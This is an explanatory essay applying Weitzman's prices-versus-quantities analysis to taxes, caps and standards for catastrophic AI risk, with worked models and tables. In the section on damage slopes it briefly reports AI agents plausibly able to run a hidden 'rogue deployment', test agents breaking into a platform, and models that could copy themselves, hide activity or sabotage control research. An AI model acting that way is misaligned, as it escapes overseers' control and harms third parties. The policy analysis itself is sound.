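# Prices versus quantities for regulating catastrophic AI risk

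## What does it mean to regulate AI risk by price or by quantity?

A government that wants less of a harmful activity can put a price on it or limit its amount. A tax on motor fuel raises the price but lets drivers buy as much as they like. A fishing quota limits the catch and lets the market set the price of fish. Economists call the tax a price instrument and the quota a quantity instrument. They have tended to prefer prices, while most other people lean towards limits. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) found no general justification for either preference. A tax and a limit can produce the same result if the government knows everything relevant. Otherwise the results differ, and the better choice depends on the harm and the industry.

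Weitzman's examples came from pollution and economic planning, but the same choice also arises with artificial intelligence, where the harm is a catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean severe and irreversible damage, such as the loss of human control over AI systems or their use to build biological weapons. A regulator cannot tax or cap the catastrophe itself, so it has to regulate something that comes before it, such as the number of chips, the size of training runs or the release of a model to customers.

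### The cost that a developer leaves out

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a developer is deciding whether to train a stronger model. The model would earn its owners $10 billion and benefit nobody else. It also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion, of which $500 billion would fall on the owners. The owners go ahead because their $10 billion gain exceeds their expected loss of $0.5 billion. But the world's expected loss is $20 billion, twice the gain. The $19.5 billion that the owners leave out is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision.

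This argument doesn't assume that the developer is reckless. Its staff would suffer in a disaster too, but they would bear only a small part of the total harm. Competition makes the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may underinvest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Faivre and Cen similarly write that private firms collect the gains from the most advanced models, while the catastrophic risk falls on society and on future generations, who have no say. They also concede that any estimate of the expected harm is speculative, which makes the harm difficult to price.

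### Taxes, caps and standards

A price instrument charges for each unit of an activity and lets firms choose the amount. The textbook case is a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Firms then cut the units that are worth less to them than the harm those units cause, and keep the rest. A carbon tax is a familiar example.

Among AI measures proposed in a bill, the closest to a tax on catastrophic risk is a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes it as a measure against mass unemployment, with revenue for housing, infrastructure and care. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a token tax in a long list of options meant to raise revenue or to address the local costs of data centres, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power. A token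 tax would still be a price instrument, because it makes each token more expensive however the revenue is spent. But its rate would have no particular connection to the risk of a catastrophe, so it would not be a Pigouvian tax on that risk.

Liability for harm is also a price instrument, although payment comes after the harm. A haulage company that must pay for the damage its lorries do has a reason to hire careful drivers and make fewer trips. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to a model of two developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). The more money a developer stands to lose if its system proves unsafe, the more valuable the system has to be before the developer will deploy it. In that model, the developer must put up the money beforehand because nobody would be left to pay after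 an extinction.

A quantity instrument fixes the amount of an activity and lets its price adjust. In its plainest form it is a cap, a ceiling on the total, such as so many tonnes of cod a year. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one for AI: a ceiling on the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable. (Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running AI models.)

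Governments often use permits to divide up an industry-wide cap. Each permit gives its holder the right to a fixed amount of the capped activity, and a tradable permit can be sold. The European Union has run a carbon market of this kind since 2005, and Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a similar market for the compute used in high-stakes training runs.

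A licence is permission to carry on an activity at all. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi licences is setting a quantity. Driving licences don't fix the number of drivers, because the state gives one to everybody who passes the test. A law requiring a licence for every large training run would set a quantity if the regulator fixed the number of runs, but not if it approved every run that met its conditions.

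Another kind of rule, the performance standard, works like the driving test. It requires a measured level of safety but leaves the method to the developer. In car crash tests, for example, the car has to protect its occupants at a given speed, and the carmaker decides how. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which the most advanced models would have to go through technical testing as aircraft do. A performance standard sets no charge or limit on training, so a developer that passes can train as many models as it likes.

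Required safeguards are sometimes better than a tax for purely practical reasons. Weitzman's example is an open-pit mine that leaks pollutants into nearby waterways. Regulators can't meter the seepage, so they can't tax it by the litre, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed a given technology. Such a rule is stricter than a performance standard because it dictates the method. The risk from an AI model looks more like this seepage than like emissions that a gauge can measure.

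### Damage and cost at the margin

To decide how much of an activity the government should allow, economists compare marginal damage with marginal abatement cost. Marginal damage is the expected (probability-weighted) harm to others from one more unit of the regulated activity. Marginal abatement cost is the private value that a developer gives up by doing one unit less. "Abatement" comes from pollution economics, where it means cutting emissions. The first cuts usually cost little, because a company drops its least valuable projects first, and the cost rises as cuts reach more valuable projects.

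A simple model makes this exact. Let E be the amount of the regulated activity, in any convenient unit. The private value of one more unit is

8 + θ − b(E − 6)

and the marginal damage is

8 + d(E − 6).

Here b is how fast the private value of another unit falls as developers do more, and d is how fast the damage from another unit rises. b is 2 throughout, and d is 1 for now. θ (theta) is a surprise in the value of AI to its developers, and is zero for now. The first expression is also the marginal abatement cost, because a developer who forgoes the last unit loses the value of that unit. Straight lines are a fair approximation over a modest range around E = 6, although real costs and damages won't be linear.

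With these numbers the private value of another unit is 20 − 2E. Without regulation, developers carry on until another unit is worth nothing to them, which happens at E = 10. Marginal damage is 2 + E, so by then the last units do others a great deal of harm for very little private gain. Cutting back one unit at a time gives this:

| Cut in E | Private value given up | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
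| 10 to 9 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 9 to 8 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 8 to 7 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 7 to 6 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 6 to 5 | 9 | 7.5 |

The cuts are worth making down to E = 6. Together they cost developers 16 and prevent 40 in damage to everyone else. Cutting one more unit would cost 9 and prevent only 7.5 in damage. The marginal damage and marginal abatement cost lines cross at E = 6, where both equal 8.

The best amount here is not zero. Some people will object to that, but the model can also represent their view. No unit is worth more than 20 to a developer, so anyone who believes that even the first unit does more than 20 of expected damage should want a ban. For that person, the choice between a tax and a cap hardly matters.

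### Why a tax of 8 and a cap of 6 do the same thing

Suppose the government taxes each unit at 8. Developers expand the activity until another unit is worth only 8 to them, which happens where 20 − 2E = 8, so E = 6. Suppose instead that the government caps the activity at 6 and auctions six permits. Developers bid the price of a permit up to 8, the value of the last permitted unit. The activity, the damage, the cost to developers at the margin and the government's revenue (6 × 8 = 48) are the same under both policies. If the government gave the permits away, developers would keep the 48, but E would still be 6.

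This is why *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) can treat a plan to auction permits for building compute and robots as effectively a tax on them. But the rate has to be right. A tax of 2, which a legislature might choose for the revenue, would leave E at 9.

Weitzman calls the two instruments formally identical under perfect certainty. If the regulator knows that the lines cross at an activity of 6 and a value of 8, it can use either a tax of 8 or a limit of 6, whatever the slopes b and d. It has to know both lines to find either number, so a tax does not need less information than a limit, although its supporters often claim that it does.

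The identity depends on each additional unit being worth less to a developer than the one before, which might not be true for AI. In a race where the developer with the best model wins the whole market, each unit could make the next one more valuable. A developer facing a tax would then do either as much as it could or nothing, and no tax rate would produce an amount in between. Weitzman mentions this exception in a footnote.

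### What uncertainty changes

In practice, the regulator has to announce its rule without knowing θ, whereas developers learn what AI is worth to them before they act. A tax therefore holds the price steady and lets the amount of dangerous activity vary, while a cap does the reverse. Suppose θ is equally likely to be +4 or −4. If it is +4, AI is more valuable than the regulator expected. Developers expand to E = 8 under the tax of 8, but under the cap they stay at 6 and the permit price rises to 12. If θ is −4, E falls to 4 under the tax, while the cap still allows 6 and the permit price falls to 4.

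Neither the tax nor the cap produces the best amount. With d = 1, the best amount is about 7.3 when θ is +4, so the tax allows too much and the cap too little. When θ is −4, the best amount is about 4.7, so the tax allows too little and the cap too much. Weitzman derived a formula in the two slopes that shows which instrument comes closer.

A regulator could avoid the problem by announcing a whole schedule, with one tax rate for each possible value of θ. Weitzman thinks this is impractical because the schedule would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and often only the producer knows θ. An AI company surely knows better than any regulator what its next model is worth. The problem would also disappear if the regulator could adjust the tax or the cap continually and firms responded at once. In practice, rules stay in force until somebody revises them, so the error persists until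 then.

How much the error matters depends on the case, and Weitzman gives an extreme example. An emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. The authorities could order airlines and branches of the military to provide them, but this would be wasteful because some providers' flights cost far more than others'. Or they could offer a price per flight. The cheapest providers would then supply the flights, but nobody could be sure how many planes the price would bring. If too few came, the rescue would fail, and any beyond the required number would be useless. Weitzman would therefore choose the order, despite the waste.

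The choice between a tax and a cap on AI depends on how suddenly the danger changes as activity increases. A cap is attractive if the danger rises sharply beyond some amount of activity. If the danger rises gradually, a tax that misses its target slightly does little harm, while a rigid cap may prevent valuable work for little gain in safety.

Proposals under discussion in late 2026 include all three kinds of rule, but two of them, waiting periods and required audits, are hard to classify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) discuss both. A waiting period is closest to a quantity instrument because it holds one use of a new model at zero for a fixed time, however safe the model is. An audit sets no level of safety by itself, but it belongs with the standards because a regulator needs audits to find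 out whether a developer has met a standard.

| Proposal | Kind of rule | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|
| Token taxes | Price instrument | Osmonbekov; Ramzanali |
| Compute taxes | Price instrument | Ramzanali; Faivre and Cen |
| Compute permits | Quantity instrument | Christoph; *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* |
| Limits on research compute | Quantity instrument | Larsen and Dean |
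| Waiting periods | Quantity instrument | Amodei; Lifland |
| Required audits | Performance standard | Amodei; Lifland |

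## When does a cap beat a tax?

A cap beats a tax when, as activity grows, its damage rises faster than its private value falls. In the model, this means d is larger than b. Weitzman derived this result, and because the model uses straight lines, school algebra is enough to derive it here.

### How far each rule misses

Because the surprise θ is zero on average, the best tax to announce in advance is still 8 and the best cap is still 6.

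If the regulator could see θ, it would choose the amount at which private value equals marginal damage:

8 + θ − b(E − 6) = 8 + d(E − 6), so E = 6 + θ/(b + d).

Under the tax, developers carry on until another unit is worth only 8 to them:

8 + θ − b(E − 6) = 8, so E = 6 + θ/b.

Under the cap, E stays at 6.

So a surprise ought to move activity by θ/(b + d). The cap doesn't let it move at all, and misses the best amount by θ/(b + d). The tax lets it move by θ/b, which is too far, because the charge stays at 8 while the damage from each extra unit goes up. Its miss is

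θ/b − θ/(b + d) = (d/b) × θ/(b + d).

The Weitzman ratio, W, is d/b, the slope of marginal damage divided by the slope of marginal abatement cost. The tax always misses the best amount by W times as much as the cap does, so the tax comes closer when W is below 1 and the cap comes closer when W is above 1.

The cost of a miss follows from the same two lines. At the best amount, private value and marginal damage are equal. Each unit away from it widens the gap between them by b + d, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, ½(b + d) × miss². For the cap this comes to θ²/(2(b + d)), and for the tax it is W² times as much. Subtract the tax's loss from the cap's, and use the fact that b + d = b(1 + W):

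θ²(1 − W²)/(2(b + d)) = θ²(1 − W)/(2b).

Averaging over the possible values of θ turns θ² into its variance, σ². The result is the tax's expected advantage over the cap, which Weitzman calls Δ (delta):

Δ = σ²(1 − W)/(2b).

A positive Δ favours the tax and a negative Δ favours the cap.

Weitzman's own version, equation (20) in his paper, looks different:

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Weitzman writes about producing something good, such as clean air, while the model here is about something harmful. In his formula, C″ is the slope of the marginal cost of clean air, and B″ is the slope of its marginal benefit. The cost of cleaner air is the benefit lost by cutting back polluting activity, so C″ equals b. The marginal benefit of cleaner air falls at the same rate as the marginal damage from pollution rises, so B″ equals −d. With these substitutions, the two formulas are identical.

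### Two worked cases

In the model θ is +4 or −4, so θ² is 16 either way and σ² = 16. With b = 2, here is what happens for a gentle damage slope and a steep one:

| Damage slope | θ | Best E | E under tax of 8 | E under cap of 6 | Loss from tax | Loss from cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | +4 | 7.33 | 8 | 6 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| d = 1 | −4 | 4.67 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| d = 6 | +4 | 6.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
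| d = 6 | −4 | 5.5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

With d = 1, W is 0.5. The tax misses the best amount by 0.67 and the cap by 1.33. The expected loss is 2 lower under the tax than under the cap.

With d = 6, W is 3. Damage now climbs so fast that even a big surprise in the value of AI barely changes the best amount of AI. The cap is only 0.5 away from that amount, while the tax is 1.5 away, so the cap does better by 8. Developers respond only to the price, so the tax produces the same swing from 4 to 8 in both cases, but that swing does much more harm when damage is steep.

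The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 was a real example of a −4 surprise. Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6.6% in the United States and 7.2% in the European Union. In a carbon market covering power stations in nine north-eastern US states, the permit price dropped by 30% between the June and September auctions of 2009. Hsu calls this a missed opportunity because a polluter already below its cap had no reason to cut further, whereas a tax would have kept rewarding cuts. In a boom, a cap gives polluters more reason to cut than a tax does, because the cap binds harder and the permit price rises.

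### What makes no difference

The overall level of damage doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose every unit does 6 more damage than in the first case, so that marginal damage is 14 + (E − 6). The lines then cross at E = 4, where the value of another unit is 12. The regulator should raise the tax from 8 to 12 or tighten the cap from 6 to 4, but the tax still beats the cap by 2.

The severity of an AI catastrophe is a good reason for either a strict tax or a strict cap. To justify choosing the cap, one also has to show that the danger rises steeply over the range in which activity would vary under a tax.

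Uncertainty about the damage usually doesn't affect the choice between a cap and a tax either. Suppose the damage from each unit turns out to be 4 higher or 4 lower than expected, independently of θ. Developers don't pay for the difference, so they do the same amount as before under either rule. With d = 1, the expected loss rises by 2.67 under both, from 0.67 to 3.33 under the tax and from 2.67 to 5.33 under the cap, so the tax is still better by 2. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree on whether to use a cap or a tax, provided they agree about the slopes.

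The exception is damage that is correlated with costs, a case Pizer and Prest include when they restate Weitzman's result. If the same events make AI both more profitable and more dangerous, the cap gains an advantage that the formula above leaves out.

A regulator may not know whether such a correlation exists. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, works out what a regulator should do if it knows the average damage per unit and wants the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator can choose any schedule of charges, however complicated, but its best policy is still a fixed quantity. This holds even when marginal damage is flat, the case where Weitzman's formula most favors a tax.

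In the model with d = 0, the tax wins by 4. Now suppose that a unit does 16 of damage when θ is +4 and none when θ is −4, so the average is still 8. Under the tax, developers do eight units when each one is most harmful. Expected damage is 64, compared with 48 under the cap, and the cap wins by 12. Kang limits this result to a regulator that has little information and judges a policy by its worst case. A regulator with decent evidence that profit and danger are unrelated doesn't need to judge policies that way.

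Caution does not always favour a cap, even though a cap keeps the quantity steady. Weitzman's formula adds up average gains and losses and gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to *Quasilinearity and Its Discontents*, Schlee starts from a one-person economy in which the two instruments are exactly tied, and shows that aversion to risk over benefits can tip the choice towards the price.

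### How a tax can go badly wrong

For a given b, the tax's advantage is limited, but the cap's advantage grows without limit as d rises. With b = 2, the tax's advantage is at most 4, which it reaches when damage is flat. The cap's advantage is 8 when d is 6, and 36 when d is 20.

A flat cost curve is just as bad for a tax. If developers have many projects of about the same value, a small mistake in the tax rate brings in or shuts out a great many of them. If d stays at 1 but b falls from 2 to 0.5, the tax goes from an advantage of 2 over a cap to a disadvantage of 16. If b is very large, hardly anything changes the amount of activity, so the choice between the two rules makes little difference.

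Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. Bourany (2023) goes further in the lecture slides *Price vs Quantity*, claiming that quantity regulation is preferred in most cases. This doesn't follow from Weitzman's result, because which instrument is better depends only on whether d is larger than b, and nothing in the algebra makes one order more common than the other. The two instruments differ in how large the loss can be when the wrong one is chosen.

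Uncertainty about the slopes also counts against a tax. So far the regulator has known b, and therefore how strongly developers respond to a price. In a footnote, Weitzman lets the strength of that response vary around its expected value, with a relative variance δ² (so that δ² = 0.25 if the response is equally likely to be 50% stronger or 50% weaker than expected). The tax's advantage becomes

Δ = σ²(1 − W(1 + δ²))/(2b).

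With d = 1 and δ² = 0.25, the tax's advantage falls from 2 to 1.5. Eliminating it would take a δ² of 1, which is so much uncertainty that the regulator would have to think developers equally likely to respond twice as strongly as expected or not at all. So uncertain slopes are a reason to lean towards a cap when W is already close to 1, but a fairly weak one when W is well below 1.

Weitzman gives several examples of activities where missing the target slightly does a lot of harm. One is a river with just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming. Another is a factory that needs a specialised ball bearing. Extra bearings go into storage, but a shortage leaves machines and materials idle all along the production line, and the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings. He thinks quantities are the better signal wherever production needs this sort of coordination.

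Weitzman also notes that companies almost never run themselves by setting internal prices and letting each division maximise its profit. Ford and General Motors tried this on a small scale in the 1960s and gave it up. This is weak evidence against taxes, as Weitzman partly concedes, since firms may exist precisely to handle the things that prices handle badly. But it makes it harder to believe that prices are better as a general rule.

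### A handful of frontier developers

The model has treated AI developers as one company. With several of them, a regulator that uses quantities has to decide how much each may do. Weitzman first considers separate quotas that the holders can't sell. Let n be the number of developers and ρ (rho) the correlation between the surprises that hit them, where 1 means that they all get the same surprise and 0 means that the surprises are unrelated. If the developers are otherwise alike, then

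Δ = (σ²/(2b)) × [1 − W(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)].

With one developer, or ρ = 1, this reduces to the old formula. As n rises or ρ falls, the W term shrinks and the tax does better.

This is because unrelated surprises partly cancel out, so the total stays fairly steady under a tax even though each company's activity varies a lot. A tax also moves activity to the companies with the most valuable use for it, while fixed quotas leave some companies with allowance they hardly need and others with too little.

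Here is the steep case, d = 6, in which a cap on a single developer wins by 8:

| Developers | Correlation (ρ) | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | Quotas | 6.1 |
| 5 | 0 | Tax | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | Quotas | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0 | Tax | 3.9 |

The correlation between developers' fortunes matters far more than the number of developers. Going from five developers to a hundred makes almost no difference if they all do well or badly at the same time.

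Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet, are few and look highly correlated. They train similar models on similar chips and sell them to many of the same customers. When a new training method makes one company's next model more valuable, its rivals usually have something similar before long. Some surprises, such as a failed training run or a lost lawsuit, hit only one company, so ρ is below 1. But with five developers and d = 6, the tax beats quotas only if ρ is below about 0.17, which is hard to believe. The case for a tax when there are many independent producers is a good one for farms or small factories, but it gives little support to a tax on frontier AI.

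The argument for a tax weakens further if developers can trade permits. In another footnote, Weitzman rates tradable permits, an idea he credits to the economist John Dales, above individual quotas. Permits end up with the companies that value them most, and the industry behaves like a single producer again. With five developers whose surprises are unrelated and d = 6, the tax beats fixed quotas by 1.6, but tradable permits beat the tax by 1.6. So having several independent developers is a reason to prefer a tax to fixed quotas, but not to a working permit market.

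Regulators can also set quotas for some producers and prices for others. Weitzman imagines a fishery with a large lake, where the average cost of a catch is fairly flat, and a small but prolific pond, where costs curve more sharply than benefits. If surprises in the two places are unrelated, the best policy is a quota for the lake and a price for the pond.

### Where the formula stops working

Weitzman replaces the true curves with straight lines around the best amount, and justifies this by assuming that the uncertainty about costs is small. With AI it may be large. In the steep case above, the straight line for marginal damage is already wrong at E = 4, where it gives −4, which would mean that dangerous activity benefits other people. If marginal damage can't fall below zero, the expected loss from the tax is 8.3 instead of 9, and the cap's advantage is 7.3 instead of 8. This correction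 doesn't change the conclusion, but a sudden jump in danger somewhere between 4 and 8 would be a more serious problem, because it couldn't be predicted from the slope at 6.

Malcomson (1978) criticised the approximation in *Prices vs. Quantities: A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, which appeared in the same journal as the original paper. Weitzman (1978) answered in the same issue with *Reply to "Prices vs. Quantities"*.

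Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015), in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, let both marginal cost and marginal benefit curve, and let the surprise multiply part of the cost, where Weitzman had it add a fixed amount. They find that Weitzman was largely right. The expected result of a quantity rule still doesn't depend on how uncertain costs are, while the expected result of a price does, and with enough uncertainty a price might do more harm than good. They take this as support for his remark about disastrous prices, although they still regard the slopes as the best guide to the choice. *Environmental Instrument Choice in a Nonlinear World*, however, finds that small changes in the variance and other parameters can greatly affect which instrument is best.

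Those parameters are also hard to measure. Hsu points out that even in electricity generation, which economists have studied for decades, a range of abatement costs is extremely hard to estimate, let alone whether the cost curve is steep or flat relative to the benefit curve. Estimates for AI are unlikely to be better. An estimated W of 5 or 0.2 would be useful to a regulator, but an estimate of 1.2 would be of very little use.

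Weitzman offers Δ as a benchmark for weighing what the model leaves out. For example, if Δ puts the tax ahead by 2 but a cap is easier to enforce, the regulator can ask whether the easier enforcement is worth more than 2. He also notes that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, prices will be easier to change, but the agency may also be more likely to give in to special interests.

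The formula also assumes that the regulator sets its rule once and doesn't revise it as the consequences unfold. Pizer and Prest find that the results can change significantly in a dynamic setting. Part of the reason is that Δ is proportional to σ². If the regulator revises its rule often enough that surprises reach only 2 between revisions, σ² falls from 16 to 4. The tax's advantage in the gentle case then shrinks to 0.5, and the cap's advantage in the steep case shrinks to 2. In an industry that changes as fast as AI, how often the regulator can revise its rule may matter as much as which instrument it picks.

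Activity also can't be negative, which complicates the comparison. In *The Weitzman price corner*, Goodkind and Coggins (2015) look at industries that respond to a tax by cutting pollution completely or not at all. They find that when costs are very uncertain, these all-or-nothing responses give the tax an extra advantage, sometimes enough to overturn a recommendation for a cap.

In the model, a tax can beat a cap even when the formula favours the cap, because the formula allows E to fall below zero. Take b = 0.5 and d = 0.6, so that W is 1.2 and the formula favours the cap by 3.2. When θ is −4, the formula predicts that developers will respond to the tax by cutting E to −2. They would actually stop at zero, which is closer to the best amount of 2.4. Correcting this lowers the expected loss from the tax from 10.5 to 6.8. The cap's expected loss is still 7.3, so the tax is better by 0.5.

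Weitzman's assumptions also exclude the corner case where the best amount is zero whatever θ turns out to be. The right cap and the right tax are then both bans, so there is no difference for Δ to measure. But with b back at 2, a tax has to be above 24 to work as a ban, because the first unit is worth 24 to developers when θ is +4. If the regulator set the tax at 20, thinking that was high enough, developers would still carry out two units of the activity when θ was +4. A cap of zero is the safer way to impose a ban because it works without any estimate of what AI is worth.

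## How steeply does expected damage rise as AI becomes more capable?

A cap beats a tax when marginal damage rises very fast as capability increases. People who want a cap on AI often assume that AI is tolerably safe up to some level of capability and disastrous beyond it. They may well be right, but such a threshold makes the expected-damage curve steep only if the regulator has a fair idea of where it is.

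### Why damage might rise steeply

The most discussed reason to expect a steep rise is that AI could speed up its own development. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. If models come to do most of the research, each generation could build the next one faster, which is called recursive self-improvement. A small gain in capability would then bring a much larger one soon afterwards, leaving less time to test the results. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop and describes two camps. One expects rapid acceleration and less human control over AI, and the other regards AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

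Amodei proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest capping the capability of the models that companies may use for AI research. Their best guess is a rule that such models must have finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They also want to delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research meant to keep it under control.

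Expected damage from biological weapons could also rise steeply, but for a different reason. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If AI help gives an amateur a 70% chance of success at each step, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. At 80% per step it works 11% of the time, and at 90% it works 35% of the time. Each improvement adds 10 percentage points per step, but the second raises the attack's overall chance of success by about three times as much as the first.

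Loss of control might work similarly. Operators can switch off a misbehaving model unless it can copy itself, hide what it is doing and run without them. Gaining the third of these abilities may turn a model from a nuisance into something unstoppable. *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, concluded in June that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. People could presumably still shut down a minimal one.

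### Why it might rise gradually

Some harm grows in proportion to use. If every conversation with a chatbot carries the same tiny chance of helping a fraudster, twice as many conversations cause twice the expected harm, so marginal damage is flat.

Defences also tend to fail one at a time. Somebody trying to build a biological weapon has to get past the model's safeguards, then the suppliers of the materials, then the police, and doctors and vaccines can still limit the harm after an attack. If each defence fails at a different level of AI capability, the danger rises in many small steps. Amodei adds that the size of the risk isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. Better safeguards would raise the level of capability at which expected damage climbs sharply.

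Smaller accidents may come first and give people time to react. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cautions that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories could take far longer to affect the world outside.

These arguments are convincing for fraud and most cybercrime, but less so for extinction or a pandemic, where the last defence to fail matters far more than the others. So it seems fair to assume, as advocates of a cap do, that expected damage rises sharply past some level of capability, and to see what follows.

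### A cliff in an unknown place

Let q be the capability of the most advanced AI, measured in points on some scale, and let each unit of activity add one point. A catastrophe costing D happens if q passes a threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but the regulator can assign it a probability density f(q), which is the probability per point that it lies near q.

One more point of capability does harm only if the threshold happens to lie within that point. The marginal damage is therefore

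D × f(q)

and its slope, the d of the earlier formulas, is

D × f′(q),

where f′(q) is how fast the density itself is rising.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 points. Each point of progress through that range then adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, so marginal expected damage is D/100 throughout, where D is the damage from a catastrophe. Crossing the threshold causes all the damage at once, but expected damage rises at a constant rate because the regulator doesn't know where the threshold is. Flat marginal damage is the standard case for a tax.

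A bell curve is more realistic, since most people think some locations are more likely than others. Suppose the density is normal with standard deviation s. Marginal damage then rises fastest one standard deviation below the most likely location, where its slope is 0.242 × D/s². If D is 1,000, the steepest slope is 9.7 when s is 5 and 0.27 when s is 30. The slope falls by a factor of 36 because a curve six times wider is also six times lower, so it rises a sixth as high over six times the distance.

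That comparison takes each curve at its steepest point, which is not necessarily where a regulator would stop. In the model, the regulator stops where marginal damage is 8. With b = 2 and surprises of +4 or −4 as before, this gives:

| | s = 5 | s = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance below the most likely location | 10.7 points | 30.2 points |
| Chance that the threshold is lower still | 1.6% | 16% |
| Slope of marginal damage (d) | 3.4 | 0.27 |
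| Weitzman ratio (W) | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| Better instrument | Cap, by 2.9 | Tax, by 3.5 |

Under a tax, a surprise of +4 takes developers two points further than planned. When s is 5, those two points raise marginal damage from 8 to 17. When s is 30, they raise it from 8 to 8.5, and the overshoot does little more damage than the regulator had expected.

For any bell curve, the slope equals the marginal damage multiplied by the distance to the threshold's most likely location and divided by s². With marginal damage at 8 and b at 2, a cap wins only if that distance is more than a quarter of s². That is more than 6.25 points for s = 5 and more than 225 points for s = 30, and few people would worry about a threshold 225 points away.

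Disagreement between experts also flattens the curve, even if each expert is confident. Suppose ten experts each estimate the location with a standard deviation of 5, but their best guesses are spaced 10 points apart. A regulator that trusts them equally has to average their curves. The average is flat to within 2% across the middle of the range, although each expert's curve alone might have been a good argument for a cap.

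Averaging can also favor a cap. Suppose the advisers agree on the most likely location, but half think s is 5 and half think it is 30. Ten points below that location, the slope is 4.3 if s is 5 and 0.14 if s is 30. The average is 2.2, just above b, so a cap is slightly better. The more confident advisers, who think s is 5, affect the average more because their slope is much larger.

AI has already passed many levels of capability without a catastrophe. If crossing the threshold would have caused a disaster promptly, the regulator can rule out thresholds at those levels and spread their probability over the rest. This multiplies marginal damage and its slope by the same factor. At the stopping point in the s = 30 case, the slope would rise from 0.27 to 0.32, still far below b.

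The usual argument for a cap is therefore stronger when regulators have credible knowledge of where the threshold lies than when they don't. The slope rule doesn't support the claim that a cap is needed precisely because nobody knows where the danger begins, although there may be other good reasons for a cap. Ignorance doesn't make AI any safer, either. In the table, the regulator who is less sure where the threshold lies accepts a 16% chance of having passed it, ten times what the other regulator accepts. Anyone who finds 16% intolerable should want a much higher tax as well as a much tighter cap.

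### Past the most likely location

Marginal damage rises until the peak of the bell curve and then falls. By then AI has probably already passed the threshold for catastrophe, so another point of capability adds little to expected damage. The slope of marginal damage, d, becomes negative, and economists call such damage non-convex.

A mildly negative slope increases the tax's advantage, from 4 when marginal damage is flat to 6 when d = −1. But with s = 5 and D = 1,000, the slope reaches −9.7. Marginal damage then falls faster than marginal private value, and the amount at which the two lines cross is worse than the amounts just above and below it. To find the right amount, the regulator has to compare the total damage and total value of stopping early with those of going on.

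Non-convex damage also makes the usual test of a tax, whether it equals marginal damage, unreliable. With s = 5, marginal damage is 8 at both 10.7 points below and 10.7 points above the threshold's most likely location, so a tax of 8 passes the test at both points. But the chance of having crossed the threshold is 1.6% at the lower point and 98.4% at the upper one. If a surprise carried developers past the peak in marginal damage, a regulator that kept matching the tax to marginal damage would start to cut the tax, which would encourage them to go further.

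A fixed tax rate avoids this problem unless each unit is worth more to developers than the one before, an exception Weitzman notes in a footnote. Self-improving AI might fit that exception, because each advance would make the next one cheaper. In that case, an enforced cap could still hold developers to the target, while a tax might not.

### How well could anyone know the threshold?

The best public scale of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines at least four test scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.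 The record rose from 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026.

By November 2026 the record had risen to 174, according to Globaia, which uses Epoch's data. At the old rate it would have gained about 6 points in those five months, but it gained more than 11. Some of this may be noise, since Epoch's 90% interval for the June record runs from 159 to 166. But growth in the index has sped up before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person.

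At 14 index points a year, an s of 5 is about four months of progress and an s of 30 is more than two years. Anyone who claims that s is 5 is therefore claiming to know when AI will become catastrophic, give or take four months, or about two months at the pace of late 2026. Hardly anyone claims to know this so precisely, so the wide curve looks much closer to the truth for a general threshold on a general scale.

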